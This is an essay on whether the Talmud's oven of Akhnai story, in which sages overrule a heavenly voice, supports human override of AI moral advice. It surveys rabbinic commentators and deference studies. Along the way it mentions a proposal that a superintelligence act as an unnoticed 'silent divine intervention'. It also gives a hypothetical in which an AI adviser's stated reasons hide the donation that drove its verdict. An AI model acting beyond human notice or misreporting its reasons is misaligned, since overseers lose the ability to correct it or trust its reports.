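# Disanalogies between a heavenly voice and superhuman AI moral advice

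## The oven story and the question it raises about AI moral advice

The oven story appears in the Babylonian Talmud, the central text of rabbinic law, on leaf 59b of the tractate Bava Metzia. A group of sages disagree with a colleague about whether a certain clay oven can become ritually impure. A voice from heaven announces that the colleague is right, but the sages still rule against him because the law "is not in heaven". Readers usually take the story to be about who may interpret Halakha, the Jewish religious law developed by the sages and their successors. More recently, some people have used it to argue that if people could overrule heaven, they may also overrule an artificial intelligence that judges moral questions better than they do.

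Whether the story supports that conclusion depends on how similar an AI adviser is to the voice, and short retellings tend to leave out some of the relevant facts.

### The dispute, the signs and the voice

The dispute is about a technical point of biblical purity law, under which a clay vessel can become impure only if it is whole. Someone has cut an oven crosswise into segments and put it back together with sand between them. According to the notes in COJS's *Babylonian Talmud Bava Mezia 59a-b*, an online copy of the older Soncino translation, the question is whether such an oven still counts as complete or is now legally broken. Rabbi Eliezer ben Hyrcanus, a sage of the first and second centuries, held that it was no longer a complete vessel and so stayed pure. The other sages held that it still worked as an oven and could become impure. The Talmud calls it the oven of Akhnai, from a word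 for snake, because the sages wound their arguments around it as a snake coils.

According to the translation in Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai*, Rabbi Eliezer gave every answer in the world during the debate, and the sages accepted none of them. He then said that if the law agreed with him, a carob tree would prove it, and the tree tore itself out of the ground and landed a hundred cubits away (some say four hundred). The sages replied that one does not bring proof from a carob tree. He called on a stream, which ran backwards, and they said that one does not bring proof from a stream either. He called on the walls of the study hall, which began to topple. Rabbi Joshua, who led the opposition, scolded the walls for meddling in an argument between scholars. The walls did not fall, out of respect for Rabbi Joshua, but they stayed leaning out of respect for Rabbi Eliezer.

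Finally, Rabbi Eliezer appealed to heaven. A heavenly voice (in Hebrew *bat kol*, a voice that announces God's judgment and ranks below prophecy) asked the sages why they were disputing with Rabbi Eliezer, when the law agrees with him everywhere. Rabbi Joshua replied with half a verse from Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven." The Deuteronomy passage, which intertextual.bible's *Texts in Conversation* places beside the Talmud passage, reassures the Israelites that God's commandment is close at hand and that nobody needs to cross the sea to fetch it. Rabbi Joshua used the verse to make a point about who decides the law.

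The Talmud then asks what he meant. Rabbi Jeremiah, a later sage, explains that the sages pay no attention to a heavenly voice because God already gave the Torah at Mount Sinai, and the Torah says to follow the majority (Exodus 23:2). One of the rabbis meets the prophet Elijah and asks how God reacted. Elijah says that God smiled and declared, "My children have triumphed over Me." God laughs in the older translation and chuckles in the more literal one in *Bava Metzia 59b*. The story then becomes much less cheerful, as the sages ostracize Rabbi Eliezer.

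The heavenly voice gives a verdict without reasons. Its single sentence endorses Rabbi Eliezer's rulings in every case, but it does not discuss the oven or identify a flaw in the sages' reasoning. The sages had already listened to Rabbi Eliezer's arguments at length and rejected them, so the voice added only heaven's authority.

### Writers who apply the story to AI

Sigal Samuel draws the parallel most explicitly in a Vox article, *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI’s biggest problem* (2025). She retells the story and says that today's debate is essentially the same one, with an "AI god" in place of the divine voice. Her concern is superintelligence, a machine vastly smarter than any human, and she argues that even one with perfectly good values might leave people so little to choose that their lives would lose meaning. She then put the story to two AI researchers who share the rabbis'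 names.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of a book predicting that AI will kill everyone, remembered the story well and more or less sided with his namesake, Rabbi Eliezer. He wants a superintelligence built once someone knows how to do it safely, and he wants it to act on what most people would want if they knew everything it knew. He suggested that it should perhaps work as a "silent divine intervention", so that nobody has to choose whether to heed it. That avoids the sages' problem without solving it, because people cannot overrule an intervention they never notice.

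Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, sided with Rabbi Joshua. He said of human values, "It is not an external truth. It is our truth." He reaches the sages' conclusion for a different reason. In the story, heaven has a view about the oven, and Rabbi Joshua never calls it mistaken. If Bengio is right that questions about human values have no such outside answer, a machine cannot be better than people at finding one, and people need no special justification for overruling the machine.

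An opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post by the chief executive of the insurance company Lemonade comes closer to the moral question. The writer asks why we should keep human deliberation at all if AI settles disputes more fairly than any judge, and answers that Rabbi Joshua insisted deliberation "has value independent of whether it produces correct outcomes". This is the writer's interpretation, because neither Rabbi Joshua nor Rabbi Jeremiah mentions the value of deliberating. The Talmud gives Rabbi Joshua one short quotation, and Rabbi Jeremiah's explanation concerns a text already given and a rule about majorities. The idea may well be true, but it needs a defence that the story does not supply.

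In *Halakhic Ruling by AI*, an exchange on the website of the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham, a reader asks whether "not in heaven" rules out halakhic decisions by machine, since God gave the law to human beings and their understanding prevails even when it misses the objective truth. Abraham replies that the machine rules as a human being would have ruled, because it imitates human judgment. This is a fair answer for a machine that predicts what rabbis would say. But an adviser that outperforms rabbis will sometimes disagree with them, and that is when the question of overruling it arises. Another reader asks why he should put aside his own view in favour of the machine's, and Abraham replies by asking who told him to.

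### What superhuman moral advice would be

Putting aside one's own view in that way is deference, which means adopting a view because the adviser holds it and not because one sees the reasons for it. A patient who takes a pill on the doctor's word defers, but one who reads the trial results and finds them convincing does not, even if the doctor provided them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) warns against both blind deference, which exposes people to an AI's hidden errors and biases, and irrational scepticism, which makes them reject judgments better than their own. The paper defends a "total evidence" account, on which people should weigh an AI's verdict along with everything else they know. On the rival view, preemptionism, the verdict of a good enough authority should replace a person's own reasons.

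Human override is people's power to decide against the advice, and their use of that power. It concerns what people do, whereas deference concerns what they believe, so someone may be persuaded that an adviser is right and still decide the other way, for instance because a rule or a promise binds them. The sages may have been in that position, since nothing in the story implies that they thought the voice was wrong about the oven.

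Superhuman moral advice is advice on what is right from a source that answers moral questions correctly more often than the people it advises. Such a source can still make mistakes, and the definition assumes that moral questions have better and worse answers. It also sets a higher standard than some well-known proposals do. The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu described an artificial moral adviser in 2018, and *AI as IA* (2025) counts such a system as superhuman at moral reasoning. But their adviser works out what follows from the user's own stated values, which it could do flawlessly even if those values were bad.

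This report supposes that an AI can give superhuman moral advice, though nobody has shown that any AI does. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) offers one reason to take the supposition seriously. It argues that a superintelligence would probably surpass people morally, because people's judgments shift with how a case is framed, they fail to do what they believe is right, and they cling to a moral framework once they have it. These weaknesses show that people could be surpassed, but not that machines will surpass them. Framing affects machines too. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite work in which incidental emotional context shifted language models' moral judgments by more than 30%.

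Zhu and Lazar are still optimistic, and their evidence is the better reason to consider the supposition now. Professional philosophers had listed the points a good analysis of each of a set of moral dilemmas should cover, and Zhu and Lazar asked AI models to write their own lists for the same dilemmas. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points. In a wider comparison of eleven models, points that only the models raised outnumbered points that only the philosophers raised by 2.26 to 1.

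These results support only limited conclusions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86.2% of the philosophers' points, more than one of the three leading models did, so the task can hardly be measuring fine judgment. Because the models are scored against the philosophers' lists, a perfect score would show that a model agreed with the philosophers, not that it surpassed them. Zhu and Lazar say they cannot place the models' full written analyses below, at or above human level, because no humans did that task for comparison. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of older models, found that models equalled or beat lay people on published dilemmas, but that several did worse than lay people at picking out what mattered in new cases full of irrelevant detail.

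So the evidence supports competence, with gaps, but developers are planning for more. In its constitution for the AI model Claude, which sets out how the model should think and behave, Anthropic hopes that where Claude "sees further and more truly than we do" it can help people see better. The constitution also puts broad safety, which includes not undermining human oversight, ahead of Claude's own ethics. Anthropic's main stated reason is that its attempt to give Claude good values might have failed. That is a reason to keep human override while the doubt lasts, but it hardly applies to an adviser whose judgment has proved better than ours.

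### The parallel as an argument

The oven story seems to offer a reason for overriding an adviser that, unlike Anthropic's, still holds when the adviser is right. The argument runs as follows.

1. The heavenly voice was a better guide to God's law than the sages were.
2. The sages nevertheless had the right to rule against it.
3. An AI that gives superhuman moral advice stands to the people it advises as the voice stood to the sages, in every respect that bears on that right.
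4. Therefore those people have the right to decide against the AI's advice, even when it is more likely than they are to be correct.

Within the story, the first two premises are fairly secure, and God's good humour can be read as endorsing the second. For a reader who gives the Talmud no authority, the sages' refusal is an example that persuades only if their reason for refusing was good. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which also depends on that reason. Proof of an AI's accuracy would count heavily against overruling it if the sages refused because a voice might not really come from God, but accuracy would hardly matter if they refused because the law gives the decision to a majority of scholars.

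Samuel uses a stronger version of the argument. If even a literal voice from God does not settle what people should do, then a machine, which surely has less claim on them than God has, does not settle it either. Mois Navon, a rabbi who reviewed Anthropic's document in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), makes a related point when he writes that unless Claude is "God-like" it should answer to an outside authority with a broader grasp of reality. But Samuel's argument works only if the AI has no claim to be heeded that the voice lacked, and it may have some.

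A superhuman AI differs from the heavenly voice in four ways. It can give reasons for its verdict, whereas the voice gave none. People can test an AI on many cases and count its mistakes, but the sages had no way to do this with heaven. The voice spoke for the author of the law, while an AI neither wrote the norms it applies nor rules over anyone. People can also manipulate an AI into changing its verdict, and nobody in the story suspects this of the voice. An AI's reasons and tested record seem to make it harder to overrule than the voice, but its lack of authority and openness to manipulation seem to make it easier.

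### A hospital committee and the last bed

Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed left and two patients, Anna and Ben, who need it tonight. The doctors think that either would probably survive with the bed and probably die without it, and see no medical reason to prefer one over the other. Anna has two small children. Ben has no children but has been waiting longer. The hospital's ethics committee votes five to two for Anna. The hospital also consults an AI, which answers that the vote is wrong and Ben should have the bed.

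The AI has a better record than the committee. Outside reviewers re-examined 100 earlier cases, each a choice between two options, with more time than the committee had had and without knowing which verdict was whose. They judged the AI right in 90 and the committee right in 80. The AI and the committee agreed in 80 of the cases, so only the other 20 help much in judging tonight's disagreement. In those 20, the reviewers sided with the AI 15 times and with the committee 5 times. If the reviewers judged well and tonight's case resembles the earlier ones, the odds are three to one that the committee has made a mistake.

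Disagreement of this kind is real. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found systematic differences between the choices of language models and those of people in kidney allocation, using patients described by such facts as age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The differences don't show who chose better. The invented hospital at least has a record to consult. The hospital's rules give the decision to the committee, and the AI has no vote. The committee has an hour to question the AI, vote again or let its decision stand.

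## Identifying what the sages' refusal rested on

If the hospital committee lets its vote for Anna stand and cites the sages as precedent, somebody will ask what gave the sages the right to refuse. A ground of refusal is the reason someone gives for overruling a source, such as doubt about it or a rule about who decides. In the Talmud, Rabbi Jeremiah's ground was the rule of following the majority. He did not explain why a majority should prevail over a voice that knows better, and commentators have argued about that for roughly a thousand years. Some think the sages never really went against God, while others think they did so knowingly and were right to.

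Rabbi Eliezer was the individual in the story, and a majority forced its decision on him. Many people nonetheless cite the story in support of the individual who interprets the law for himself and accepts no authority. Blau, in *Authority, Heavenly Voices and the Interpretation of Torah*, credits the philosopher Walter Kaufmann with noticing that this gets the story backwards. Aspaqlaria's *The Legislative Authority of a Bas Qol* (2005), a short survey of the main readings, adds that in all of them the question is whether to keep to existing rules of decision despite supernatural evidence, and none of them leaves the sages free to decide as they please.

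### A voice that did not mean what it seemed to mean

Nissim ben Jacob, an eleventh-century Tunisian scholar whom later writers call Nissim Gaon, saw that the sages' ruling against God's stated opinion was hard to explain, since people keep Halakha in order to do God's will. According to Bednarsh's *Lo Ba-Shamayim Hi* (Hebrew for "it is not in heaven"), he offered two explanations, and in both the sages did what God wanted.

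One reading depends on the voice's wording. The voice declared that the law agrees with Rabbi Eliezer everywhere, which is a strangely broad answer to a question about one oven. Most readers take the breadth as emphasis. Nissim Gaon took it as a hint that the law follows Rabbi Eliezer everywhere else, but not here. On this reading, the sages obeyed the voice by ruling against him, and Aspaqlaria allows that the voice may have led them to their decision. The reading is ingenious, but "everywhere" is an odd way to say "everywhere but here", and Rabbi Joshua's reply does not suggest that he noticed a hint.

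On the other reading, the voice was a test. Deuteronomy 13 warns that God may let a false prophet work real wonders to find out whether the people will stay loyal to the law. Nissim Gaon suggested that heaven likewise sent a voice that did not express God's opinion of the oven, and that the sages passed the test by keeping to their procedure. Bazak (2024) reports in *My children have defeated Me* that, in the same commentary, Nissim Gaon also suggested the tree, the stream and the walls might all have had natural explanations. Bazak suspects that Nissim Gaon felt forced into these readings because he could not accept a legal decision that openly opposed God's will.

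The end of the story is evidence against Nissim Gaon's reading. God says that His children have triumphed over Him, which, as Bednarsh points out, implies that God really had sided with Rabbi Eliezer. If the sages had merely understood the voice correctly, they would not have triumphed over God. The line fits a little better with the idea that the voice was a test, since someone who sets a trap may be pleased to see it fail. Either way, Nissim Gaon bases the refusal on doubt about what the voice meant. He would have expected the sages to obey if they had known that it was giving God's sincere opinion of this particular oven.

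### The voice that favoured the school of Hillel

The sages did obey a heavenly voice on another occasion. Two schools, named after the teachers Hillel and Shammai, argued for three years, each insisting that the law followed its view. A voice then announced that both opinions were the words of the living God, but that the law followed the school of Hillel (Eruvin 13b). The passage explains that Hillel's school earned this because its members were patient and agreeable, and taught their opponents' view alongside their own and put it first. In his column *It Is Not in Heaven*, Michael Abraham, the rabbi who answered readers' questions about rulings by machine, calls the decision for Hillel's school the most emphatic ruling in the history of Halakha.

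Anyone who thinks the sages simply ignored heavenly voices needs to explain why Jewish practice follows both Rabbi Joshua, who ignored the voice about the oven, and the school of Hillel, which a heavenly voice endorsed. The two are hard to reconcile, and the Talmud's own editors noticed the conflict. In Yevamot 14a they assume that Rabbi Joshua would have ignored the voice about Hillel as well. In Eruvin 6b they mention him as the sage who pays no attention to heavenly voices, as if others might.

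The Tosafists, medieval scholars who wrote the glosses on the Talmud called Tosafot, asked why one voice counted and the other did not. They gave two answers, which lead to very different grounds for the refusal.

The first explanation is that the voice about the oven came only to save Rabbi Eliezer's honour. He had called on heaven in front of his colleagues and would have looked foolish if it had not answered. Bednarsh describes this as a white lie, which God could tell because He relied on the sages to see through it. Nobody's honour depended on the voice about Hillel, so the sages could accept what it said. Abraham objects that it is unclear how the people in the room were supposed to tell the difference.

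Aspaqlaria tries to avoid the conclusion that God lied. It suggests that both opinions about the oven may have been legitimate, as the voice later said of the two schools, and that heaven only meant that Rabbi Eliezer wasn't wrong. But the voice also said that the law agrees with him, which is what the sages denied. Aspaqlaria takes the answer about honour to mean that heavenly voices have no legal authority, while Bednarsh takes it to mean that they normally do. Bednarsh's reading fits the Tosafists' question better, because they were trying to explain why the voice about Hillel did count.

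The Tosafists' other answer is that the voice about the oven went against the majority, which the Torah commands people to follow, while the voice about Hillel agreed with the majority, since Hillel's school was the larger. This answer doesn't require doubting the voice's sincerity. They explained that a voice was still needed to confirm the majority's view because Shammai's school was sharper.

The schools could not have settled the matter by themselves. Hillel's school wins if the larger number decides, and Shammai's wins if the greater intellect does. A vote on which rule to use would have raised the same question, because the sages would have had to decide whether to count the voters or weigh their intellect. According to Bednarsh, the Tosafists' own explanation is that heaven could decide because the ordinary procedure had reached this deadlock.

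Abraham offers the deadlock as his own proposal, not as the Tosafists' view. He reads the Tosafists as saying that the voice clarified the majority rule by confirming that numbers count even against sharper minds. This would give heaven a larger role than breaking deadlocks, since clarifying the rules can shape every later decision. There would be no deadlocks to break as long as people had some agreed way of deciding. Abraham thinks that in a real deadlock even Rabbi Joshua would have had to listen, because he could not have stayed stuck forever.

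Shammai's school could reply that, by its own rule, intellect decides, so a voice in favour of numbers contradicted the law and could be ignored because the law is "not in heaven". Abraham notes that some later Talmudic sages continued to rule with Shammai. Whether a voice is breaking a tie or overruling a majority can therefore depend on who is judging. Blau reports that the commentator Maharsha saw a similar quarrel in the oven story and read Rabbi Eliezer's signs as accusations against the other sages. The carob, which is slow to bear fruit, stood for unproductive scholars, the stream for their lack of humility, and the toppling walls for people who argue in order to win. On this reading, Rabbi Eliezer accepted majority rule in general but denied that this majority deserved to benefit from it.

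Some commentators drew a different distinction. Or Sameach, a commentary on the code of the medieval philosopher Maimonides, holds that a voice settling a particular law carries no weight, but that one telling people whose rulings to follow may. Aspaqlaria reports this reading without much criticism, but the voice about the oven, which the sages refused, also seems to have said whose rulings to follow. Maimonides himself gave heavenly evidence no weight in any legal dispute. Bednarsh infers that, for Maimonides, the law must follow Hillel because most later sages found Hillel's reasoning better, and the voice made no difference.

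The disagreement had practical consequences. Jacob of Marvège, a French Tosafist of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, wrote a book of legal answers that he said he had received from heaven in dreams. Bednarsh observes that Maimonides could never have written such a book, but a Tosafist could, so long as the questions were still open and the answers weren't given to protect anyone's honour. Ovadia Yosef, a later authority, still refused to rely on the book because he thought the Tosafists trusted only events that many people had witnessed, and a dream may be nothing more than the dreamer's own thoughts.

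### The Ran: the voice was right and the sages were right to refuse it

Nissim of Gerona, a fourteenth-century Spanish scholar known as the Ran, accepted the conclusion that Nissim Gaon had tried to avoid. In a sermon passage translated in Torah in Motion's source collection *Rabbinic Infallibility*, he writes that everyone saw that Rabbi Eliezer was closer to the truth, and that heaven ruled in Rabbi Eliezer's favour. But the sages declared the oven impure, "even though they knew they were agreeing against the truth". The Ran holds that any other ruling would have broken the Torah, because their own reasoning still pointed to impurity.

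On the Ran's view, a judge has to decide a case on the basis of the arguments. The heavenly voice gave no reasons, so however good it was as evidence, it did not change the arguments.

The Ran tied this to a broader duty. Deuteronomy 17:11 forbids people to turn aside from the high court's ruling to the right or to the left, and an early rabbinic commentary applies this even when the court tells them that right is left. Nachmanides, a Spanish scholar of the previous century, had suggested among other things that God protects such a court from error, so anyone who thinks it is mistaken is probably mistaken himself. The Ran's argument doesn't depend on that protection. In his sermons, translated on Sefaria as *Derashot HaRan*, he says that people must heed a prophet only if he speaks the truth, but must heed a sage either way. His example is Rabbi Joshua, the hero of the oven story. Rabban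 Gamliel, the head of the court, ordered Rabbi Joshua to appear before him with his stick and his money on the day Rabbi Joshua had calculated to be the Day of Atonement, and Rabbi Joshua went.

Bednarsh sets out the Ran's reasons why God would want a legal system that can knowingly reach the wrong answer. Some generations have no prophets, so a law that depended on revelation would eventually leave people without rulings, whereas every generation has people who can reason. Other people can also find the hidden mistake in an argument and rebut it, while a charlatan with convincing signs can fool the crowd and even great sages. The Ran thought that a court confined to argument would get the law right more often overall. He also thought it would hold the community together, and that this justified a wrong ruling in the case of the oven.

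These reasons differ in strength. Blau objects that the scarcity of prophets explains why people need sages, but not why the sages should ignore a prophetic message when they have one. He is right about this, since a shortage of doctors is no reason to turn away one who is available.

The argument from fakery is stronger, although another of the Ran's own sermons complicates it. In AishDas' *Derashos haRan*, he says that God performed the wonders of the Exodus in Egypt because it was full of expert magicians, so a sign they could not reproduce had to be more than a trick. He adds that God left Moses with a speech impediment so that nobody could attribute his following to eloquence. The Ran evidently believed that people could establish some signs beyond doubt, and he says that the sages recognised Rabbi Eliezer's signs as true. The danger of fakes therefore cannot be a reason for doubting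 those signs. It can only be a reason for adopting a rule in advance that makes no exception when people feel certain a sign is genuine, because a good fake could make them just as certain.

The appeal to inspection has support on the same page of Talmud as the voice about Hillel. According to the passage in Sefaria's *Eilu V'Eilu*, Rabbi Meir had no equal in his generation, but the law did not follow him because his colleagues could not fully understand his reasoning. However, the page also mentions a disciple at Yavne who could produce a hundred and fifty arguments for the purity of a creeping animal that the Torah explicitly calls impure. Clever reasoning can evidently mislead people, just as signs can. In defence of inspection, the Ran can say that the disciple's colleagues could examine his arguments one at a time, while a bare announcement gives no reasoning to examine.

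The Ran then raised a serious objection to his own view. He believed that the Torah forbids things because they harm the soul, even when nobody knows how, so something the sages wrongly permit will still do harm. In Bednarsh's paraphrase, doctors who agree that a poison is harmless do not save the patient who swallows it. The objection does not arise for thinkers who held that the commandments have no purpose beyond God's having willed them. For them a mistaken ruling does no damage, since God wants people to do whatever the sages decide.

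The Ran gave two replies. In one, he accepts the harm and argues that it is worth bearing. The passage translated in OU Torah's *Right and Left* compares the law to digestion. People need digestion to live, but it sometimes injures them, and nature makes no exception for those cases because it can benefit people only most of the time. The constant danger to the law is disagreement, which could split the Torah into two Torahs. Leaving doubtful cases to the sages removes that danger and does little harm, since the wisest people make the fewest mistakes. Bednarsh speaks of authorities who decide correctly in 99.9% of cases, but that figure is an illustration, and the Ran's argument requires only that errors be rare.

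The other reply denies that any harm remains, because obeying the sages does the soul so much good, and God loves it so much, that it cancels whatever damage the forbidden act would have caused. An unhealthy food can be harmless in the right conditions in the same way. This reply is no use to a reader without the Ran's faith, because it assumes a God who values obedience and a soul that benefits from it. The comparison with digestion is more useful to such a reader, since every legal system has to tolerate some wrong rulings.

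But a court, unlike digestion, can choose what it does. The comparison shows that a policy of following the sages is worth its occasional mistakes, but not that the sages should go through with a mistake they have already noticed. To justify that, the Ran has to rely on the danger of making exceptions. Sefer ha-Chinuch, a medieval book on the commandments that Torah in Motion also quotes, argues most bluntly that people should put up with one error, because if everyone acted on his own opinion, the religion would fall apart, and the nation with it.

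How persuasive this is depends on how much harm an error would do. The oven story is about ritual purity, so a wrong ruling would not kill anyone. Nachmanides defends obedience even when a life is at stake. In the passage that OU Torah translates, he imagines someone asking how he can put an innocent man to death, and tells him to follow the court. Abraham takes the opposite view of a similar case. Two qualified witnesses convict a man of murder, and then two relatives, whom the law disqualifies from testifying, expose the witnesses as liars. A judge who strictly followed the rules would ignore the relatives and execute the accused. Abraham says that the court must withdraw from the case because the judges now know the truth, and he concludes that such rules are approximations which give way when they clearly produce the wrong result. The older sources disagree too. In the Jerusalem Talmud,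 the duty to obey covers only a court that calls right "right" and left "left".

So the Ran's reason is convincing when the ruling concerns an oven, but much less so when it concerns an execution. It is also hard to reconcile with the voice about Hillel, as Blau observes, since that voice apparently did influence the law. The Ran could borrow the Tosafists' claim that the schools were deadlocked. If they had no way to reach a ruling, there was no human ruling for heaven to overturn.

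### Abravanel and Heller: refusing heaven on principle

Blau finds the argument from the scarcity of prophets incomplete and credits Isaac Abravanel, a fifteenth-century statesman and Bible commentator, with supplying what it lacks. On Blau's account, Abravanel reasoned that if later revelations could carry legal weight, even if they only interpreted what Moses had received at Sinai, people would get used to asking prophets what the covenant means. They would then ask for new instructions, and eventually some prophet might tell them that the covenant no longer applied. To keep the revelation at Sinai final, the sages had to refuse every later message that concerned the law, however authentic.

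On this account, a more impressive voice would be more dangerous, because people would be readier to accept the next one. Aspaqlaria cites a Talmudic precedent in which Joshua, Moses' successor, refused to use prophecy to recover laws that the people had forgotten. Blau also connects Abravanel's idea with a play on words by the commentator Tzvi Hirsch Chajes, who derived God's word *nitzchuni*, "they have defeated me", from the Hebrew for eternity. On that reading, God is saying that His children have made the Torah eternal. A reader of Aspaqlaria named Yehoshua Kahan replied that the grammar plainly gives "defeated me", and that he knew of no passage where the rabbis used the verb in the other sense.

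Abravanel's slippery-slope argument depends on a prediction, and the heavenly voice that favored Hillel counts against it. If the sages did follow that voice, the authority of Sinai survived. Anyone who wants to apply Abravanel's reason without exceptions has to attribute Hillel's victory to the agreement of later sages, as Bednarsh does on behalf of Maimonides.

Aryeh Leib Heller (1745–1812), who lived in Galicia, went furthest. In the introduction to his *Ketzot ha-Choshen*, he asks why Jewish tradition praises people who find new insights in the Torah, since a true insight must already be there and a false one isn't worth having. He answers that God gave the Torah to human beings to be settled by human reason, "even if it does not accord with the truth", so a new idea is worthwhile if it is sound by human standards. Bednarsh explains that, for Heller, God valued having partners in developing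 the Torah above ultimate truth. If He had wanted heavenly truth, He could have listened to the angels who argued against creating human beings.

This changes the answer to the poison objection. The Ran conceded that the poison was real but argued that it was rare, or that obedience counteracted it. Heller held that a proper ruling by the sages makes the poison harmless. In the blessing over the Torah, Jews thank God for planting everlasting life among them, and Heller took this to mean the power to create such life by interpretation. As Bednarsh puts it, God has committed Himself to adapting reality to the sages' decisions.

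Heller drew on the Ran's treatment of another Talmudic story, summarised in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Torah Was Given to Man*. God and His heavenly academy disagree about whether a certain skin lesion makes a person impure, and they send for a human expert, Rabbah bar Nachmani. The Ran asked how anyone in heaven could dispute the point with God, and answered that God sees the truth but human intellect establishes the law, so heaven needed a human being. In the version Bazak quotes, God had said "pure", and Rabbah dies saying "pure". The story therefore supports the claim that people decide the law, but not the stronger claim that their decision stands when God disagrees.

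The law of sacrifices raises a possible objection to Heller. Under the rules in Torah in Motion, a high court must bring a sin-offering if it mistakenly permits something forbidden, the people act on its ruling, and the court later discovers the mistake. If the ruling had made the act harmless, it is hard to see what needs atonement. Heller could answer that the court brings the offering when it discovers the mistake itself, so human reasoning has corrected human reasoning without a heavenly voice intervening.

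The harder problem is that Heller's explanation rests only on God's preference. Bednarsh says that why God wants human partners is a mystery beyond our grasp. A believer can accept that, but anyone else would have to show independently that people's working out an answer is worth more than having the right one. The voice favoring Hillel is also harder for Heller to explain than for the Tosafists, since a God who wanted human reasoning for its own sake had no obvious motive to interrupt it. The best Heller can say is that the schools had argued for three years and exhausted their reasoning.

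### Choosing a ground

Someone who cites the story cannot hold all these views at once. Nissim Gaon held that the sages followed God's real opinion, while the Ran held that they knowingly ruled against it. The Tosafists who appealed to the majority would have let a voice break a tie, but Abravanel's reasoning rules that out. For each ground for refusal, the table lists the feature of the voice it depends on and the change that would have removed the sages' reason for refusing.

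| Ground of refusal | Feature of the voice | What would remove the ground | Why follow the voice about Hillel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissim Gaon: the voice hinted that this case was an exception | Doubtful sincerity: its plain words hid its meaning | A voice that clearly meant this oven | It meant what it said |
| Nissim Gaon: the voice was a test | Doubtful sincerity | Knowing that it gave God's real opinion | It asked for nothing against the Torah |
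| Tosafists: the voice saved Rabbi Eliezer's honour | Doubtful sincerity | No honour at stake | Nobody's honour depended on it |
| Tosafists: the Torah requires majority rule | Conflict with a majority | A deadlock, or a majority on the voice's side | It sided with the larger school |
| The Ran: people can examine and rebut reasoning | Lack of reasons | Arguments that the sages could check and accept | The schools' arguments had settled nothing |
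| The Ran: a rare mistake is worth bearing to preserve the system | Rarity of error: the voice seldom has a mistake to correct | Frequent or very costly mistakes by the sages | There was no settled ruling to upset |
| Abravanel: Sinai must remain the final revelation | Non-human origin: it was a new revelation | The same view from a human scholar, by argument | Later sages agreed with Hillel anyway |
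| Heller: God wants human reasoning for its own sake | Non-human origin | The same view reached by human reasoning | Human reasoning had run out |

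## Asking the adviser for reasons and checking them

The Ran defended the sages partly by arguing that a bare announcement gives people no reasoning to examine. An AI can supply its reasoning, so the hospital committee may not be able to use that defence. The committee should at least ask the AI why Ben should have the bed. Suppose the AI answers that both patients need the bed equally and would benefit equally, that relatives will look after Anna's children whatever happens, and that in such a case it is fair to treat whoever has waited longer.

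That answer can fail to help the committee in several ways. The reasons may be unsound, because a fact is wrong or the facts do not support the conclusion. They may be sound but unfaithful, meaning that something else produced the verdict. Or the members may ignore the reasons and defer to the adviser.

An answer can pass one of these checks and fail another. If Anna has no relatives nearby, the AI's reasons are unsound, even if they are what led it to pick Ben. Suppose instead that every fact is right, but Ben's file mentions that he once gave money to the hospital. A member deletes that line and asks again, and the AI switches to Anna. Its original reasons were sound but not faithful, because they left out the donation, which made the difference. A member who changes her vote because the AI is usually right has deferred to it, even if its reasons are both sound and faithful.

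Faithfulness may seem unimportant once the reasons are known to be sound. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, give an example in which it makes no difference. Sonja, a biologist, has a running joke with her colleague Rahij that each of them has botched the statistics in their latest paper. One day Rahij's joke prompts Sonja to think back over her draft, and she realises that she did make a mistake. Rahij didn't know about the mistake, but Sonja can now see it for herself. In the same way, a committee that finds the argument from waiting time convincing can keep it after learning about the donation.

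But unlike Sonja, who could check her whole draft, the committee may not be able to check the whole case. An adviser that had settled on Ben because of his donation could list true considerations in his favour and leave out those in Anna's. Members who checked each stated reason would find nothing wrong. So the more the members rely on the AI to have considered everything, the more its faithfulness matters.

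### Whether people judge by the reasons they get

People who receive reasons don't necessarily use them. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) ran three studies in Britain to find out what makes AI moral advice persuasive, reported in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They used everyday dilemmas, such as one in which somebody has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online.

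In Study 1, 189 people read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice favouring either the selfish option or the generous one. The AI model GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants then marked on a 100-point slider what the person should do. Their answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after generous advice. The supposed source made no significant difference to the answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

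In Study 2, 490 people answered a dilemma and then asked a chatbot their own questions. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be either helpful or useless. The useless version advised somebody with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from -50 to 50, participants rated the helpful version's advice at 38 on average and the useless version's at -33. Both groups then saw the same sensible-looking advice about the original dilemma and answered the dilemma again. The advice changed people's answers, but their opinion of the chatbot had no detectable effect on how much their answers changed.

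If people ignore who is advising them, they may be judging the advice by its reasons. Study 3 tested this with 663 people, who all used the helpful chatbot and received selfish advice. One group read the reasons from the earlier studies. Another read a recommendation without reasons, which the researchers padded to the same length by restating the dilemma. The last group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

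Good reasons moved people no more than the bare recommendation did. The bare recommendation shifted answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, and the absurd reasons shifted them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice looks good enough and defer to it if nothing is obviously wrong.

The good reasons in the study mostly elaborated on the benefits of an extra $100, which participants already knew about from the dilemma. The study shows that a recommendation can influence people by itself, but a reason that had not occurred to them might have influenced them more. The researchers had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, and they advise caution about that result.

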